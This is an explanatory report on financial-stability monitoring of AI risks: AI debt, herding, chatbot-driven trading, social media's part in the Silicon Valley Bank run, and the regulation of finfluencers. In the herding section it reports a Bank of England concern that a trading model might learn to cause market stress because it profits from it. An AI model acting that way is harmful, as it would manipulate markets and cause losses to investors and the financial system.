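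In August the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) warned of a possible disorderly fall in markets. By November the Board's members were also worried about AI debt, which companies could struggle to repay if their revenues or valuations disappoint. 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026) reports that the members made AI a priority for 2027, along with stablecoins, crypto tokens meant to keep a steady value.

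The European Central Bank (ECB) tracks much the same things. Its November review also has a special feature on large share issues and index investing. Both are relevant to bubbles, because heavy issuance was one of the signs that helped Greenwood and colleagues forecast poor returns, and an index fund has to buy whatever joins its index and pay the market price.

Federal Reserve officials have also pointed to the risk of an AI bubble, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026). The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main American financial regulators, first listed AI as a vulnerability in 2023. In December 2025 its chair, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, shifted the council's emphasis towards economic growth and announced a working group on AI.

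How much investors borrow may be the most important of the usual measures for judging the effects of promotion, since debt can pass investors' losses on to lenders. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England found in July that borrowing in share markets had increased significantly since December 2025. Randall adds that the FSB and American and Canadian regulators cited rising borrowing by individual investors in recent warnings.

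### Herding and false news

International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff interviewed investors, academics and AI vendors for the October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, and herding was among the risks of generative AI that interviewees mentioned most. The staff also found that AI-driven funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while most actively managed share funds took more than a year, though faster trading doesn't by itself show that funds are herding.

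The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the possibility in April 2025 that a trading model could learn that it makes more money during market stress and then act to cause such stress. This form of manipulation would come from a firm's own trading software and would involve no promotion to the public.

The Financial Stability Board has gone furthest in working out what authorities could measure. It surveyed its members for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) and received 28 replies. Fewer than half of the respondents collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often. Only a few collected any data on whether AI makes markets move together.

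The FSB found little evidence so far that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes. It also had no direct way to measure them, so it suggested three substitutes:

- how many financial institutions use each popular AI model or source of training data
- whether the use of AI goes with larger or more similar price movements
- how much freedom AI trading systems have to act without a person

As an example of the second, it pointed to research on ChatGPT outages.

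The first indicator would miss much of what worries people about shared-model herding, because it counts institutions. If every bank used a different model and ten million amateur investors all used ChatGPT, the indicator would show no concentration. It could also give a false alarm if a hundred banks used one model only to summarise emails. The FSB's later guidance also focuses on institutions. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) describes 12 practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. These practices don't apply to an individual promoter running fake accounts.

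The FSB suggests monitoring fraud and false news by counting AI fraud cases, incidents in which AI-made falsehoods influence investors, and customer complaints. It fears that such falsehoods could set off a flash crash (a sudden plunge in prices) or a bank run. It does not discuss false stories that slowly inflate a price. Complaints would be a particularly poor guide to such stories. People seldom complain about an investment tip while they are making money, so complaints could stay low throughout a bubble and jump only after the crash.

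Some central-bank economists are studying herding more closely. Hansen and Lee, who tested AI traders in the laboratory, work for the Federal Reserve, and a conference session in May, the Atlanta Fed's *Policy Session Four* (2026), included a talk on language models, herding and stability. But this research does not yet amount to regular monitoring.

### Why "vibe trading" might be dangerous

*Preparing for systemic risks in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Fauvrelle and Rohár, 2025), a European Stability Mechanism blog post, is the fullest official account of herding among amateurs. It covers vibe trading, in which amateurs let a chatbot choose their trades, and its main concern is speed. An amateur normally has to decide on a trade and then place the order, which spreads trades out over time. Suppose 100,000 people each want to sell $1,000 of a share that normally trades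 $50 million a day. Spread over two weeks of trading, their orders add $10 million a day, which the market could probably absorb. If software places them all in the same minute, $100 million of sales arrive at once, and the price may fall a long way before enough buyers appear.

Fauvrelle and Rohár compare this to GameStop, "but at much faster speeds", and to the crash of 1987. The 1987 comparison fits better. Many large investors then used programs that sold automatically as prices fell, so they sold together without having to persuade one another. GameStop's buyers were reading and encouraging one another on a forum.

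The post contains no trading data, and other evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Anand and colleagues, some identical copies of one model stayed in a fund while others left it. Baldinger's investors moved towards index funds after an AI assistant became available. Vibe trading would probably need a common trigger to synchronise trades, such as news that leads most models to the same recommendation. No authority appears to publish figures on how many amateurs let AI place their trades, which would be the obvious first thing to monitor.

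### Twitter and the run on Silicon Valley Bank

The run on Silicon Valley Bank is the best case for monitoring social media as a financial-stability matter. By March 2023 the bank's bonds had lost much of their value because interest rates had risen quickly. Most of its deposits were too large for American deposit insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money before others did. American Banker's *Twitter helped kill Silicon Valley Bank. Are other banks at risk?* also mentions management lapses and a lack of urgency among supervisors.

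In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) asked whether Twitter made matters worse for American banks in general. They collected 5.4 million tweets about banks, going back to January 2020, and measured how much people had tweeted about each bank before the run. The timing matters because tweets during the run could be a result of a bank's trouble.

Banks that were already heavily discussed on Twitter lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run, a figure the first draft put at 6.6 points. Cookson and colleagues used share prices because banks report deposits only quarterly, but the quarterly figures also showed larger withdrawals at heavily discussed banks that were already vulnerable.

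The order of events supports their interpretation. The June 2023 draft by Cookson and colleagues shows that the conversation began with tweets using the bank's stock ticker, which investors use. Tweets using the bank's ordinary name surged later that day, many of them from people in the start-up world, where the bank had most of its customers. In hourly data, heavy tweeting about a bank also preceded falls in its share price.

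The attention seems to have mattered more than what the tweets said. The first draft reported that negative tweets hurt share prices within minutes, but the 2025 revision finds that a large volume of tweets, particularly widely shared ones, amplified the risk of a run, while negative sentiment did not. A depositor who sees everyone discussing a bank may expect others to withdraw, which is a reason to withdraw even if the depositor thinks the bank is sound.

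The pattern also holds in calmer times. In *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times*, Gam, Liu and Xu (2026) studied "non-core" deposits at American banks from 2009 to 2022. These deposits include many large sums, and customers move them more readily than other deposits. The researchers sorted the banks into thirds by how many tweets mentioned their parent companies.

| Twitter attention | Response of non-core deposits to a change in profitability |
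|---|---|
| Lowest third | $1.00 million (for illustration) |
| Middle third | $1.41 million |
| Highest third | $1.74 million |

If a little-discussed bank loses $1 million of these deposits after a given fall in profitability, an otherwise similar bank in the most-discussed third would lose $1.74 million. This extra sensitivity appeared only when profits were worse than normal, and it did not appear in core deposits. Attention had more than three times the effect of negative sentiment.

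Gam and colleagues also studied what happened after Twitter raised the maximum length of a tweet from 140 to 280 characters in November 2017. Banks that had received little attention then got more tweets, and their non-core deposits became more sensitive to poor results. This is one of the few tests of how easier posting affects financial stability, although other things may have changed for those banks at the same time.

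None of this involves promoting an asset, and the banks that suffered most had real weaknesses. The customers of heavily discussed banks may also have been better connected in other ways, such as through group chats, so some of the effect attributed to Twitter may have come from those connections. But the findings suggest a worrying use for fake accounts. If attention does more damage than persuasive wording, software can harm a weak bank just by making it seem that many depositors are talking, even if the posts are badly written.

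### Could tweets give a warning?

*Social Media Monitoring to Predict Bank Runs* (2026) analysed 160,000 tweets about Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, and about other banks that had no run. Sentiment about both failed banks worsened measurably beforehand, and for Silicon Valley Bank the change was sharp enough to see by eye. Earlier, researchers at the Bank of Italy found that tweets improved forecasts of depositors' behaviour, especially at weaker banks, according to GlobalCapital's *Can Twitter predict a bank run?*.

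Using such signals would be much harder, because runs are rare. If a supervisor watched 300 banks on 250 days a year, using software that wrongly flagged a healthy bank once in 1,000 days, the supervisor would get 75 false alarms a year, compared with perhaps a handful of real runs in a decade. They would also have to act quietly, since news of an official inquiry could frighten depositors. Supervisors already know which banks have large uninsured deposits and losses on their bonds, so tweets would be most useful for choosing which of these weak banks to check first.

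### Who polices the promoters

Stability authorities look after the financial system as a whole. The Bank of England describes the main job of its Financial Policy Committee as identifying, monitoring and reducing systemic risks. Conduct regulators, which protect investors and keep markets fair, are responsible for rules about what promoters may say.

In Britain, anyone who, in the course of business, invites others to invest generally needs authorisation from the FCA or approval of the message by an authorised firm. Breaking this rule can lead to up to two years in prison. In March 2024 the FCA confirmed in guidance that the rule covers finfluencers and memes. In June 2025 it led a week of action against unlawful finfluencers with regulators from several other countries, including three arrests in Britain.

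European Union law requires people who publish investment recommendations to present information objectively and disclose their interests. In 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, reminded social media users that these rules can apply to their posts. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the worldwide body for market regulators, published a report on financial influencers in 2025. IOSCO can only recommend good practice to its members.

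American law does not require a general licence to promote securities. Anyone a company pays to publicise its securities must disclose the payment and the amount. In 2022 the reality television star Kim Kardashian agreed to pay $1.26 million to settle charges that she had promoted a crypto token on Instagram without disclosing a $250,000 fee. FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, also holds brokers responsible for the influencers they pay.

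These rules leave large gaps in the coverage of relevant promotion. The American disclosure rule covers only securities, and SEC staff said in February 2025 that typical memecoins are not securities. Unpaid enthusiasts, such as most of the people who promoted GameStop, often fall outside rules on paid promotion. An anonymous network of automated accounts may break several laws, but regulators can't enforce them until they find the network's owner.

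Even full compliance with disclosure rules might not achieve much. A "Sponsored" label barely changed what shoppers chose in a study by Salvi and colleagues, and investors traded heavily in shares promoted by spam even when the emails admitted a conflict of interest. Requiring authorisation is stronger than requiring disclosure because it can stop a message from appearing.

### What the indicators can see

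The table matches the main indicators to the steps from a cheap message to a damaging mania. FCA action led to the withdrawal of nearly 20,000 promotions in 2024, about twice as many as in 2023, but these figures depend on the FCA's effort as well as on the number of bad promotions.

| Indicator | Who collects it | How often | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share valuations | Bank of England, ECB, IMF | Reports twice a year | Whether a boom is large, but not what caused it |
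| Investors' borrowing | Bank of England, ECB | Reports twice a year | Whether losses could spread |
| AI companies' bond issues | Bank of England, ECB | In recent stability reports | Who would bear losses in an AI crash |
| Deposits that clearing houses demand from brokers | Clearing houses | At least daily | Whether concentrated trading threatens a broker |
| Financial firms' use of AI | National authorities | Yearly at most | The potential for shared-model herding among institutions |
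| American businesses' use of AI | US Census Bureau | Every two weeks | How fast AI is spreading, but not what firms use it for |
| Fraud reports that mention AI | Britain's Report Fraud | Yearly figures | Whether persuaded people hand over money |
| Promotions withdrawn or changed | FCA | Yearly figures | Whether promoters are breaking the rules |
| Volume of promotion, advertising spending, coordinated accounts | No stability authority, as far as their published reports show | None | Whether promotion is getting cheaper and more common |

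None of the stability reports described above gives figures for the three things in the last row, and the FSB's long list of possible AI indicators doesn't include them. The closest indicator the FSB suggests is a count of AI-made falsehoods, but most investment promotion isn't false news. An authority might hold such figures privately.

The two kinds of regulator partly overlap. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) shows that the FCA's chief executive sits on the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, and the chair of the SEC sits on the American council. Conduct regulators could therefore pass on a warning about promotion if they had the data.

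### A blind spot, or somebody else's job?

A stability authority could reasonably say it doesn't need these figures. Losses on small assets bought with savings stay with the buyers. If a boom grows large or attracts a lot of borrowing, the usual indicators should pick it up, whatever the cause. An authority can make banks hold more capital against losses without knowing whether advertisements, low interest rates or a new technology brought in the buyers. Collecting data also costs money, and the FSB's respondents complained about the cost of even the surveys they already run.

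Experience so far mostly supports this view. The Federal Reserve examined social media and amateur share trading in its November 2021 stability report, after the GameStop episode, and judged that the effects on stability had been limited. Memecoin losses since then have been huge for some buyers but have not caused a major bank to fail.

The usual indicators are slow. GameStop's rise and fall took about a month, which could fit between two half-yearly reports. The clearing house's daily collateral demands did respond during the episode, but by then Robinhood was hours from default. Indicators of size and debt also don't show which remedy an authority should use. Trading suspensions helped against stock spam but would have done nothing about a boom in mortgage lending.

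If authorities start counting promotions only after a damaging mania, they will have no earlier figures to compare with. A small data series started now would at least show whether promotion rises before or after prices do.

Much of the data authorities would need already exists. EU law requires the largest online platforms to keep public archives of the advertisements they carry, which show who paid for each one and how many people it reached, but not what it cost. These archives would not cover private groups or most ordinary posts. Platforms also search for networks of fake accounts, and could report how many of them promote investments.

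Brokers' records would be even more useful. When FINRA fined the trading app M1 Finance $850,000 in 2024 over its paid influencers, it found that about 1,700 of them had brought in more than 39,000 new accounts. Each influencer had a personal link, so the company could tell who had recruited whom. Records like these could show which assets the recruits bought and how much they borrowed to buy them.

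There is therefore little reason to create a new stability regime, but fairly strong reason to share a little more data. Conduct regulators are better placed to collect it because they already deal with promoters and brokers. Stability authorities most need them to report how much of the buying that follows promotion uses borrowed money. While that amount stays small, the losses are mainly a consumer-protection matter.
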